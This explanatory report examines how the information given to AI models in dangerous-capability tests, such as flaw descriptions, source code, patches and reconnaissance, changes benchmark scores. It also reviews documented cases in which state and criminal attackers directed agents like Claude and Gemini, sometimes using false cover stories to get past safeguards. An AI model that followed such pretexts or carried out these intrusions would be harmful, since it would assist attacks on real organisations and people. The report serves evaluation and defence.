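# Information supplied to AI models in dangerous-capability tests: search results, protocols, source code and reconnaissance

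## What does it mean to give a model information in a test?

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, or help a person do it, such as breaking into a company's computers or making a biological weapon. The tester sets a task, gives the model some starting material and scores the result. For example, the task might be to get into the network of a small simulated company and copy one file from its server. On one run, the model receives only that goal and a web address. On another, it also receives a folder containing the website's source code, a network diagram, a list of the software on each machine and a security consultant's report from last year. Suppose the model fails without the folder and succeeds with it.

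Both scores can be correct, because they measure different things. The bare run measures how far the model would take an attacker who starts with no information, and the run with the folder measures how far it would take one who has researched the company, bought stolen files or once worked there. The bare score alone therefore cannot show that the company is safe from a former employee with access to the same model. Nor does the success with the folder show that a stranger could do the same, since the consultant's report may have contained the hardest step. If nothing else differed between the runs, the gap between the two scores is how much the folder helped this model on this task. The exact set of facts, documents and search access that a model or a person has in a test is the *information condition*, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing it.

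### Who runs the tests and what a score decides

AI companies test their own models, and governments and independent evaluators also test some of them. The British government does this through the AI Security Institute, a directorate of its science and technology department. The institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest range so far, a network with no deliberately planted way in. The institute ran that test with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so the scores do not measure how the public versions behave.

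Such testing depends largely on the companies' consent. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the British institute would not get new models from either company, though by December the institute had published its tests of two OpenAI models. In August 2026, the White House settled on a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). In the European Union, companies can sign a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), concerns only the makers of the most advanced models. Signatories promise to bring in independent outside evaluators unless the new model is similar to one already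 judged safe or an early search finds nobody qualified.

Most large developers tie test results to thresholds they have written down in advance. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in the policies of nine companies (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to these levels, and sets a lower alert threshold that the model is meant to cross first. Once a model crosses the alert threshold, Google analyses the risk and draws up a response, usually stronger security around the model or stronger limits on its use. If the assessment finds that the model has reached none of the critical levels, Google treats it as acceptable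 for further development and release.

The information condition can do the most damage at this last step. A test that gives the model less information than an attacker would give it may produce a low score, which may then help to clear the model. Google also draws on expert judgement and other evidence, so one misleading test need not determine the decision.

Similarly, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and requires safeguards for a model at the "Critical" level even during development. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects them. On 1 September 2026, the company placed a model at the Critical level for the first time. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*,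 summarised the standard as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws independently across many well-defended systems. OpenAI's announcement, *Path to Astra*, adds the condition that the model can do this "with the right tools and access", so the capability claim depends partly on what the attacker supplies.

### Closed-book and open-book tests

The terms for the two basic conditions come from school exams. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) compared a system that looks things up in an outside source to a student in an open-book exam, then removed the source, leaving the model with only what it had stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In a *closed-book test*, the model answers from what it learned in training, with no documents and no search. A tester who asks a model to explain a published laboratory method from memory is running a closed-book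 test. In an *open-book test*, the model has relevant documents or can search for them. The same question becomes open-book when the tester attaches the paper that describes the method.

Attaching the paper and letting the model search for it both make a test open-book, but a model that searches must find the right passage before it can read it. *Retrieval* means finding documents during the task, by live web search or from a stored collection, and placing them in the model's context, which is the text it can see while it works.

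*StreamingQA* (2022), a test of how models cope with new knowledge, shows how a model can be given text from a stored collection. The researchers cut news articles into six-sentence passages, 47.6 million of them up to 2020. A separate program, trained on pairs of questions and matching passages, turned text into lists of 768 numbers, so a computer could match a question to passages by comparing lists. One version of the system then gave the model 64 retrieved passages at once. Live web search uses a search engine instead of a stored collection, and the model usually writes its own queries. Both methods can fail in ways that handing the model a document cannot, because the query may be poor or the collection may lack the document.

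A *cold start* is a test in which the model starts with only a goal and an entry point and must find out everything else about the task or target. The bare run against the small company is a cold start. The term describes what the model has at the beginning, whereas "closed-book" describes what it can consult at any point. A cold start can therefore include web access, and a model that searches well may end up well informed.

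### Three routes into the model

A model could learn in several ways that a particular version of a mail server has a publicly known flaw. It may have learned this from a security bulletin in its training data. The user may paste the bulletin into the conversation. Or the model may notice the version number during the task and look it up. The model's next action could be identical in each case.

The routes differ in who has to find the information. Knowledge from training requires no effort from the user, but it is limited to what was in the training data, which a tester usually cannot check exactly. When the user supplies a document, the user has to obtain it and realise that it matters. When the model finds the document itself, it has to detect the gap in its knowledge, search, and pick the right page from the results. A high score with supplied documents is therefore weak evidence that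 the model would have found them, and a model with a low closed-book score may still be able to use them.

In practice the routes overlap. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested a family of small models on questions both closed-book and with a passage from their own training data attached, so the same text could reach a model twice, in training and in the prompt. This required searching the whole training collection, which outside testers can seldom do for a commercial model. *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (2022) had models write out what they remembered about a question and then answer with that text in view. Such a test is still closed-book because none of the text came from outside the model. A test's answer can also reach the model through training data or search, which testers call *contamination*, and the score then no longer measures ability.

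### General and target-specific information

A second distinction is between general information, which applies to many cases, and target-specific information, which applies to one. General information includes textbooks, published methods and manuals for widely used databases, while target-specific information includes a particular company's code, its network and the habits of the person who runs its help desk.

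The distinction matters because a model is more likely to have already learned general knowledge than information about a specific target. A textbook or a well-known paper may well have been in the training data, in which case a closed-book test is largely a test of memory and supplying the document may add little. A private company's code almost certainly was not, so the model must be given it or discover it, however good its memory is. Some cases fall in between, such as the code of an open-source project, which is specific to one target but also public. A model may have seen some version of that code in training, perhaps an old one.

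Testers often lump together the two forms of target-specific information. *Reconnaissance* is information gathered about a specific target, such as its network, software versions, staff or habits. An attacker's notes on which of a company's machines answer requests from the internet are reconnaissance. *Target documentation* is existing records about the target, such as source code, manuals, network diagrams or vulnerability reports. The consultant's report in the folder is target documentation because somebody else had already written it and the attacker only needed a copy.

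### Tools, time and computing budget

Information is one of several things a tester can change. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists other methods of elicitation, the practice of drawing out the most a model can do. These include writing better prompts, giving the model a command line, keeping the best of several answers, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. Each can raise a score without giving the model more information about the task.

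Under the European code, signatories should match the elicitation abilities of the malicious users they are worried about. The code's examples are computing power during the test, rate limits, scaffolding (the software that lets a model work in repeated steps), tools, further training and prompt design. The examples don't include documents, but a company could interpret the general duty as covering them, since an attacker with a stolen manual would presumably give it to the model.

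Internet access is the hardest item to classify. The British institute's protocol lists it as a tool, alongside the command line, and the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given agents (models that act in steps on their own) access to mirror an attacker's tools. Yet the same connection that lets an agent download a program also lets it read about the target. If the score rises when a tester turns on internet access, the tester cannot tell from that alone whether the program or the reading made the difference. A vulnerability scanner raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because the scanner is a tool but a list of weaknesses it has already produced is information.

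Differences in time and budget can also confound the comparison. If a tester adds the folder and also doubles the number of steps the model may take, nobody can tell how much each change contributed to a higher score. Even with a fixed budget, the comparison isn't perfectly clean, because reading a long folder uses some of the budget and leaves less for the attack. Testers can at most change one thing at a time and report the other conditions.

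### Terms for cyberattack tests

*White-box access* means that the model has the target system's source code. For example, the tester gives it the full code of an online shop and asks it to find a way to log in as the administrator. *Black-box access* means that the model doesn't have the code and can only send requests to the shop, as any visitor could, and study the replies. The terms are also used in AI policy, where *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) applies them to how far an outside evaluator can see into the AI model itself. Below, they always refer to access to the target system.

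In the *zero-day condition*, the attacker must find an unknown flaw. For example, the model receives the running shop with no hint about where it is weak. In the *one-day condition*, the attacker knows about a flaw that is already public. For example, the model receives the same shop and the published description of its flaw. *CVE-Bench* (2025), a collection of flaws in real web applications, tests models under both conditions. It is named after the CVE list, a public catalogue that gives each known flaw a number and a short description.

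Leaving out the description does not by itself create a true zero-day test, because a model might still remember a flaw published before its training data ended. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) tested an agent on 15 public flaws with and without the catalogue description. Because of this risk, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024) treated it as critical that none of its 14 web flaws had been in the training data. Whether the model gets the source code is a separate choice, so a zero-day test may be white-box (with the code) or black-box (without it).

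### Terms for comparisons with people

*Uplift* is how much better people do with an AI model than comparable people do without it. Suppose 30 of 100 students complete a planning exercise with a model's help, and 20 of 100 similar students complete it without. The uplift is ten percentage points. The *control group* is the participants who work without the model, here the second 100 students. A *human baseline* is people's score on the same tasks, used for comparison with the score of a model working alone. For example, a tester might ask ten professional security testers to attack the small company's network and count how many copy the file.

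Uplift is the help a model gives a person, whereas a human baseline is used to compare people with a model working without help. Companies often define their thresholds in terms of uplift. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. Whether a model helps significantly depends on what those people could have read or asked without it. For a higher threshold, on novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison, in a footnote, with a world that has access only to the best AI models of 2023.

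## What information do real attackers bring to a model?

Attackers differ in what they know about a target before they use a model. The table gives a rough idea of what information four kinds of attacker plausibly have. Attackers move between rows when, for example, a novice buys a stolen password or a criminal group bribes an employee.

| Attacker | Free or nearly free | Costs money or time | Usually out of reach |
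|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice with a search engine | Published papers, open-source code, the public catalogue of known flaws, the target's website and staff profiles | Papers behind a paywall, stolen passwords on sale, weeks of reading | Private source code, internal documents, practised laboratory skill |
| Criminal group | The same public material, plus files from its own earlier thefts | Fresh credentials, large-scale scanning, copies of commercial software | Internal documents of a company that nobody has yet broken into |
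| State group | The same public material, plus records from earlier operations | Months of reconnaissance, specialist staff, equipment to practise on | Systems with no outside connection, and details the target never wrote down |
| Insider | Documents, code and network diagrams that come with the job, and knowledge of colleagues' habits | Files outside the insider's own role, and the skill to use them | Tightly restricted systems elsewhere in the organisation |

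Even a novice attacker has a search engine, so a closed-book test gives the model less information than its least informed realistic user could paste in. Novices mostly lack the ability to tell which information is relevant. They can open the catalogue of known security flaws but may not know which of its many thousands of entries applies to the system they are targeting.

An insider may have the best documents of any attacker but the least skill. An accountant at the small company described earlier might find the consultant's report on a shared drive but not know how to exploit the weaknesses it lists. A model could supply that skill. None of the documented cases below involves an insider. Perhaps insiders seldom use models this way, but they would also be hard to spot, because pasting company code into a model looks like ordinary work.

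### Operators who supplied little more than a target

In one of the most detailed public cases, the attackers gave the model little information to start with. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its model Claude as an agent, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful.

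Human operators chose the targets and entered them into the system. They also supplied mostly open-source security tools and told Claude, as a cover story, that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Claude then catalogued what each target exposed to the internet and looked for flaws. In one of the successful break-ins, it mapped the internal network and identified the most valuable databases. The operators approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimates that people did 10 to 20 percent of the work.

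Claude started cold but kept files on the services it had found, the credentials it had collected and how far each attack had got. These files allowed work to resume after an interruption or under a new operator. A test that wipes the model's memory between attempts therefore gives it less information than this group's agents had after their first session.

The model's own findings were also less reliable than a genuine document would have been. Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Reconnaissance that a model gathers may differ considerably in quality from what a tester supplies, even if the two look similar.

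A criminal case from September 2026 seems to have needed even less knowledge of any particular victim. ITPro, reporting on research by Google, described a financially motivated attacker who broke into one organisation's cloud systems and ran a group of AI agents from there. The attacker gave an AI coding chatbot a simple prompt and a set of ready-written playbooks, which were files of general instructions on how to work. In less than six hours, the campaign compromised thousands of third-party credentials. The agents scanned widely and collected what they found, so the attacker probably did not have to pick victims one by one.

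### Operators who brought stolen access and files

Many criminals start from a stolen login. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. Most of their intrusions began with compromised credentials. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used software to search them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside.

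In another intrusion, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token, a string of characters that works like a password, to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Operators in these cases often did not understand the network they had entered. They gave Claude access and a general goal, such as retrieving data, and left it to work out where the data was. A test that starts the model outside the network with no credentials would not cover this kind of attacker, who may have already bought or stolen access, the hardest step.

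Criminals also collect documentation on their targets. One of the affiliates appeared to gather reports from bug-bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, and use them for reconnaissance on specific companies. The same person claimed to have collected legitimate bounties from two of the companies they had broken into.

A single French-speaking activist held more data than the table's first row suggests. In spring 2026, the activist used Claude against European political parties, media organisations, think-tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14. The activist ran the whole campaign on stolen keys to AI services. They also built a search engine that combined the records stolen in the campaign with tens of millions of rows from earlier leaks, which a lone attacker can use as easily as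 an organised group once they are public.

State groups supplied more material about the software they targeted. Anthropic traced one espionage operation to Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha, two of them undergraduates. They targeted about 50 organisations. To look for unknown flaws, they gave Claude firmware (the software built into a device) from makers of network and security equipment. They also gave it a growing store of notes on past findings and ran laboratory copies of the products for it to attack. One of their workflows produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month.

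The same group ran reconnaissance separately. The operators chose the sectors to search, and each round of scanning added new targets to the list for the next. This is one of the few cases in which software helped choose targets. Across all its cyber cases, Anthropic found that people remained heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing the results and making money from them.

A Russian espionage operation shows how attackers can use information from one theft in the next. A person made each targeting decision, and the operators used AI to identify email and remote-access systems and to gather public information for lists of people to deceive. They stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart, learning the product's design, its suppliers and details of an unannounced model. They also combined guest records from hotel management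 systems with data from guests' own devices to focus on people connected with Ukraine. After several rounds like this, it becomes difficult to distinguish what the operators brought from what the AI model gathered.

### Biographies, test results and old flaw reports

Google sees a different set of users, those of its model Gemini, and reports several cases in which attackers pasted in a specific document. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes an Iranian government-backed group that gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get a response. A Chinese group had the model analyse results of security tests on specific American targets. Another Chinese group made simple use of general information, pasting in the introductory pages of open-source tools and asking for explanations and examples.

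In other cases, attackers used the model to gather information. One unattributed group used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all of those accounts. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who asked models for the staff hierarchy of finance, security and personnel departments at large companies. One asked for the exact make and model of a high-value target's computer, and for photographs of that person using it. Google does not measure how much any of this improved the attacks. Controlled phishing trials are better suited to measuring that.

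The largest body of general information in these reports is a free collection of more than 85,000 flaw reports, which a Chinese bug-bounty platform gathered between 2010 and 2016. Attackers experimented with a public add-on for Claude's coding agent that draws on this collection. Google Threat Intelligence Group believes that such examples steer a model towards logic errors it would otherwise overlook. That is plausible, but Google reports no comparison with and without the collection. A North Korean group instead used the public catalogue of known flaws and sent thousands of repetitive prompts about different entries, which is in effect the one-day condition on a large scale.

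In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group had not yet seen government-backed attackers reach a breakthrough capability. By November, it described attackers as increasingly moving from basic prompts to autonomous groups of agents. If that continues, operators may supply less reconnaissance because the agents can collect more of it, although attackers will still need a source for stolen credentials and private code.

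### Why biology differs from cyber

Much of what a cyberattacker needs to know about a target is public. Many companies run open-source software. When the maintainers fix a flaw, they publish the change, and an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Every organisation that has not installed the fix remains exposed. Closed products are harder to study, but the Changsha group worked from manufacturers' firmware.

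A criminal plan that Google uncovered in 2026 combined public and private information. The attackers had an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular open-source administration tool. Google Threat Intelligence Group has high confidence that they found and exploited the flaw with help from an AI model, though probably not Gemini. The flaw let an attacker skip the second step of a login. The tool's source code was public, but the exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password. A model with the source code but no credentials could have found the flaw but could not have used it to log in.

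An attacker can also install a copy of the software, try something and learn within minutes whether it worked, so experiments can partly replace missing documents. In biology, it may take days or weeks to learn that an experiment has failed, and the cause may be a contaminated sample or a handling error.

Attackers can also read published biological methods, but these leave out much of the practical skill. A protocol lists the steps, but scientists usually learn at the bench what a healthy culture looks like and which small deviations will ruin the result. A model with the protocol in its context can explain it and suggest why a step failed, but the user still has to do the lab work and describe accurately what went wrong. Scientists and publishers also sometimes withhold details that would make misuse easier. Anthropic's 2026 report, for example, leaves out the research institutions, countries,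 and specific agents and techniques in its biology cases.

Those five cases all involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. The scientists, or the programmes that employed them, chose the projects. One researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Labels on the researcher's data suggested that the group probably had physical samples of the virus. Claude contributed knowledge of the scientific literature and helped with planning and analysis. Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical and noted that its safeguards had limited the researcher to its weakest models.

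In a second case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used a stronger model, Opus 5, to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, and described access to high-containment laboratories. The model wrote the central hypothesis and the experimental design.

In both cases, the user seems to have had facilities, trained colleagues and perhaps live material, none of which a document can provide. The cases suggest that an expert brings private data and a project already under way, which a test consisting only of short questions would leave out. They are not good evidence about a novice, who might get the same plan from the model but be unable to carry it out.

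### What the companies cannot see

All this evidence comes from detected misuse. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts that it found, through automated safeguards and its own investigations, to have broken the cyber-related parts of its usage policy, but nobody knows how many it missed. For its September 2026 report, Anthropic then selected the most notable and novel cases and warned that they are not typical misuse. Counting how many of these attackers held stolen files would therefore not give a usable estimate of how common that is.

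Careless attackers are probably overrepresented in the public cases. Google Threat Intelligence Group disrupted some campaigns by exploiting the attackers' security mistakes. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of banned accounts in which at least one person had reportedly registered with an email address also used to send phishing messages. A well-prepared attacker who does the reconnaissance elsewhere and asks a model a few ordinary technical questions would be much harder to notice. The public cases may therefore overstate how often attackers use the model to gather information.

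A company that catches an attacker sees only part of the operation. Anthropic could observe only the use of Claude in the 2025 espionage campaign, so "the operators supplied a target" means only that they supplied little else through Claude. They may have spent months studying the target beforehand. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may also use different models at different stages. A document that appears to come from the operator could therefore be output from another company's model.

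Companies rarely publish full prompts or the files that came with them. Anthropic's September report included some snippets of prompts and malicious code, according to the radio station WDBO. Google Threat Intelligence Group published one short prompt in which a user claimed to have extracted a router's file system and asked for help finding flaws. Google presents the prompt as an example of a false story meant to get past the model's safeguards, so it is unclear whether the user had the files.

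Investigators who work for the victims can show how an intruder got in and what they took. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of such investigations in 2025. But the intruder's conversation with a model usually lies outside the victim's network. To learn how much a stolen file helped the attacker, an investigator would need that conversation, the evidence from the network, and some idea of how the same attacker would have done without the file, and only a controlled test can make that comparison.

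## How much does it help to tell a model what the flaw is?

An attacker can paste a flaw's catalogue description into a model for free. In 2024, doing so appeared to make a large difference. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang and colleagues tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 flaws. It exploited 13 of them (87%) in at least one of five tries when given the descriptions, but only one (7%) without them.

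GPT-4 is long out of date and 15 flaws is a small sample, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest. But later tests compare the same two conditions, and the possible reasons for the gap still apply to them.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

An agent without a description has to find the flaw before it can exploit it, so Fang and colleagues also checked how often the uninformed agent identified the right flaw. It did so for five of the 15 (33.3%) but exploited only one of those five.

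The description seems to have supplied more than the flaw's location. If finding the flaw had been the only obstacle, the agent should have exploited the flaws it found at about the same rate as the ones it was told about. It would then have exploited about four of the 15 flaws (0.333 × 0.87 = 0.29), but it exploited one. The description may also have included the kind of attack that would work and the conditions it required, or a name the agent could look up.

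This calculation has a weakness, because both percentages count the best of five tries. With the description, the agent had five chances to exploit each flaw. Without it, the agent may have identified a flaw on only one try and so had only one chance to exploit it. Single tries with the description succeeded 40% of the time, which would make the expected result 0.333 × 0.40 = 0.13, or two of the 15 flaws. One success would then be unremarkable. The paper does not report how many times the agent identified each flaw, so the expected number is somewhere between two and four.

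The agent's habits also explain part of the gap. Without a description, it typically picked one kind of attack and tried variations of it rather than going back to try another kind. It also did not search longer to make up for knowing less, averaging 21.3 actions without the description and 24.3 with it.

A newer test allows the same calculation with more flaws and a better model. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system built on GPT-5.1-Codex on 72 known flaws in 12 open-source projects for building AI agents. The system always had the source code. It succeeded in 71.8% of cases when it only had to find the flaw, 88.0% when it received a description of the flaw and only had to exploit it, and 59.3% when it had to do both.

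The product of the first two figures is 63%, close to the actual 59.3%. All three are averages over single tries, so the best-of-five problem does not apply. So for this system, the difficulty of finding the flaw accounts for most of the loss. The logs of the first full run support this, since the system did not find the flaw in 20 of its 29 failures.

Multiplying the two rates assumes that how easy a flaw is to find is unrelated to how easy it is to exploit, which is doubtful. In 13 of the 72 cases, the attack had to arrive indirectly, for example through a document that the targeted agent would read. The system found 59.0% of these flaws and exploited 71.8% when told about them, which predicts a 42% success rate for the whole task. Its success rate was 59.0%, apparently because the flaws it could find were also the ones it could exploit. Thirteen cases are few, but they show how the product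 can be too low or too high.

### Could GPT-4 have looked up the answer?

Ten days after the 2024 paper appeared, Chris Rohlf published an objection, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), pointing out that the agent had access to web search. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them only a few lines long. The flaws' official database entries linked to these exploits and were often the first search result. On this account, GPT-4 used the description to look up somebody else's exploit and ran it, rather than working out the attack itself.

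Rohlf also gave GPT-4 a description but no search access. The attempt failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contain.

The researchers released neither the prompts nor the logs, so nobody outside the original team can check what the agent did. But the published numbers limit how much the objection can explain. The agent exploited 13 flaws and Rohlf found public exploits for 11, so at least two successes did not rely on an exploit he found. Access to an exploit was also not enough by itself, since GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models scored zero on the same flaws, even with the descriptions. Rohlf's own experiment covers only one flaw.

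The objection weakens the explanation for the gap more than it weakens the 87% figure. Both versions of the agent could search the web, but only the one given the description knew what to search for. The description could therefore have helped directly or by leading the agent to useful pages, and the experiment cannot separate these effects. An attacker in 2024 would have had both the description and a search engine, so 87% is a reasonable estimate of what GPT-4 could do for that attacker with these 15 flaws, but a poor estimate of what it could work out from a description alone.

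### From source code to patch

A tester can learn which details help by adding information one piece at a time. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that finds bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of random inputs. To succeed, an agent must write an input that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired version. This is easier than a real attack, because a crash alone does not give an attacker control of anything.

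The benchmark has four levels, each adding to the one before. The scores are for GPT-4.1, released in 2025, working as an agent with up to 100 steps per task.

| Level | What the agent receives | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The source code before the repair | 3.5% |
| 1 | Also a text description of the flaw | 9.4% |
| 2 | Also a crash trace, which lists the functions, files and line numbers involved in the crash | 13.1% |
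| 3 | Also the patch and the repaired source code | 17.1% |

The description nearly tripled the score, although half of the descriptions have 24 words or fewer. The typical project has about 1,100 files and 387,000 lines of code, so knowing even one function's name eliminates most of the search. In one successful run, the description named a faulty image-reading function. The agent searched the code for that name, studied a sample image from the project, and crashed the program on its second attempt.

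Even with the patch, GPT-4.1 failed on 83% of the tasks. Much of the difficulty was in building an input that the program would accept and that would still reach the flaw. At level 1, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 43.5% of tasks where the known crashing input was shorter than ten bytes, but on fewer than 7% where it was longer than 100 bytes. A crash trace shows where the program fails, but the model still has to build the input. GPT-4.1 was weak at this, so better information could raise its score only to a limited extent.

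Because the levels are cumulative, the scores also do not show how much the patch would help without the description. The typical patch changes seven lines in a single file. A test from November 2026, described below, suggests that the patch could replace the description entirely.

Memory of old flaws probably does not explain the level 0 score. GPT-4.1 reproduced five of the 142 flaws that became public after its training data ended, which is also 3.5%.

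*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents on 40 flaws in 25 software systems. Companies had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485 for each flaw. The agents had up to three attempts at each task. With no information about the flaw, they detected between 0 and 12.5% of the flaws. With the full bug report, they exploited between 32.5 and 67.5%.

The agents' ranking also changed. OpenAI's Codex agent, running the model o3, was the best at detection with 12.5%, but three others beat it at exploitation once they all had the report. One of them, an agent running GPT-4.1, had tied for last at detection with 0% but exploited 55% with the report.

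In the full-report task, agents received a verifier as well as the report, along with any other details they needed. A verifier is a program that checks whether the exploit has worked. In one system, for example, a user could delete somebody else's project. In the detection task, the agent received the code and two user accounts and had to notice the problem. In the full-report task, it also received the identifier of the project to delete and a check that the project was gone. Some of the improvement must come from having such a precise goal, so the gap between the two tasks overstates the value of the report.

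In an intermediate condition, Zhang and colleagues told agents only the standard category of the flaw, such as a failure to check whether a user has permission to do something. With this information, the total value of the bounties that agents detected rose from $9,700 to $18,705. The size of the increase is uncertain because the totals add up the results of all eight agents. A bounty that three agents found counts three times, and one large bounty can change the total a lot.

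The finding still matters because there are fewer than 1,000 categories. An attacker who does not know the category can run the agent once for each. This would cost far more than a single run, but an attacker with enough money can do without the hint. A test that gives an uninformed agent only three attempts does not measure what that attacker could do.

### When another flaw is easier

A description can also direct an agent to the wrong place. *CVE-Bench* had three agents running GPT-4o attack web applications with 40 critical flaws. With up to five attempts, the best result was 13% without a description of the flaw (the zero-day condition) and 25% with one (the one-day condition). (The 25% is less certain, because the paper's introduction gives 13% as a one-day result.) But one agent, AutoGPT, did better without the descriptions.

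The researchers read AutoGPT's logs and found that it had sometimes exploited an easier flaw than the one in the catalogue. In a payroll application, for example, AutoGPT got in through the login form instead of the page described in the catalogue entry. This counted as a success because the benchmark accepts any of eight harmful outcomes, such as logging in as the administrator or reading a secret table.

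CyberGym's scoring is stricter. An agent at level 0 may look for any flaw, but it succeeds only if it happens to trigger the one the testers chose. An earlier version of *CyberGym*, by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), also counted inputs that crashed the repaired program, which usually means the agent had found a different flaw. The level 0 agent found slightly more of these than the informed agents did. Its 3.5% success rate therefore understates how often it found a flaw, though the additional flaws were too few to close the gap with the informed agents.

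Which scoring rule is better depends on the attacker. The strict rule fits an attacker with a list of thousands of unpatched machines that share a known flaw, because they need the agent to exploit that flaw. It makes an attacker who wants to get into one company look weaker than they are, because they can use any flaw that works.

### Scores in late 2026

The best agents now score close to the maximum on CyberGym when they receive a description of the flaw (level 1). According to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst, the best single model scored 17.9% at this level when the benchmark was new. Anthropic's Mythos reached 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies have since reported more than 90%. Companies mostly publish level 1 results, so there is usually no score for the same model without the description (level 0).

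The best substitute is *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, June 2026), a successor benchmark that gave agents the source code of 139 projects with 920 known flaws, but no description of any of them. The agent had to find a flaw, write an input that triggered it and repair the code, within 90 minutes and a budget of $10. GPT-5.4 crashed the program in 67.9% of tasks and completed all three steps in 65.9%, but its repair fixed the flaw the testers had in mind in only 22.2%.

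GPT-5.4 scores about 61 percentage points below Mythos's 83.1% at level 1 if only the intended flaw counts, and about 15 points below if any crash counts. Neither gap measures the value of a description, because the models, tasks and budgets all differ. But the choice of scoring rule changes the gap by a factor of four, which is more than most differences between models.

Shi and colleagues also ran a version in which agents received the crashing input and the crash log, and only had to repair the code. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 87.1% of tasks in this version, compared with 65.9% without the extra information. That difference can't be attributed to the information alone, because the task was also shorter.

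A bigger budget can partly make up for missing information here too. Claude Opus 4.6 crashed the program in 39.7% of tasks with the $10 limit and in 66.3% without it.

More recent models do better still. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) includes 60 crash-finding tasks, in which the agent receives the source code, the compiled program and some data about the task, but no description of the flaw. Another 56 tasks involve patching. On 5 November 2026, the top model had an overall score of 80.36%, so it must have passed at least about 60% of the crash-finding tasks, even if it passed every patching task. Where possible, the benchmark counts a crash only if the same input doesn't crash the repaired program, so these successes should mostly involve the intended flaw.

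GPT-4.1 scored 3.5% on a similar task in 2025. The flaws were different, and the task data may have contained hints, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large increase.

Low scores on the same leaderboard are harder to interpret because Vals AI counts a refusal as a failure, so a low score may reflect a model's safeguards more than its ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.07%, although OpenAI has placed it at its Critical level for hacking.

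### A description on top of a patch

The newest direct comparison found almost no benefit from a description of the flaw. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents two compiled versions of a program, one vulnerable and one repaired, but no source code or web search. The agents had to crash the vulnerable version and, for a separate score, break into a server running it. The main experiments ran with the models' safeguards disabled.

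The researchers ran 50 of the tasks both with and without a description of the flaw. OpenAI's Codex agent, now running GPT-5.6, crashed the program in 45 tasks without the description and in 43 with it. It broke into the server in 12 tasks without the description and 10 with it. Kimi K3, a weaker model, improved slightly, from 32 crashes to 35, and broke into the server in one task with the description.

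Differences this small could easily be chance. When the researchers ran 20 tasks three times each, Codex produced a valid crash in 68.3% of tasks in an average run, and in 90.0% when counting the best of the three runs for each task. The logs do show that descriptions helped in individual cases. In one, Codex went straight to the faulty part of an image program when given the description, but explored several unrelated parts first without it.

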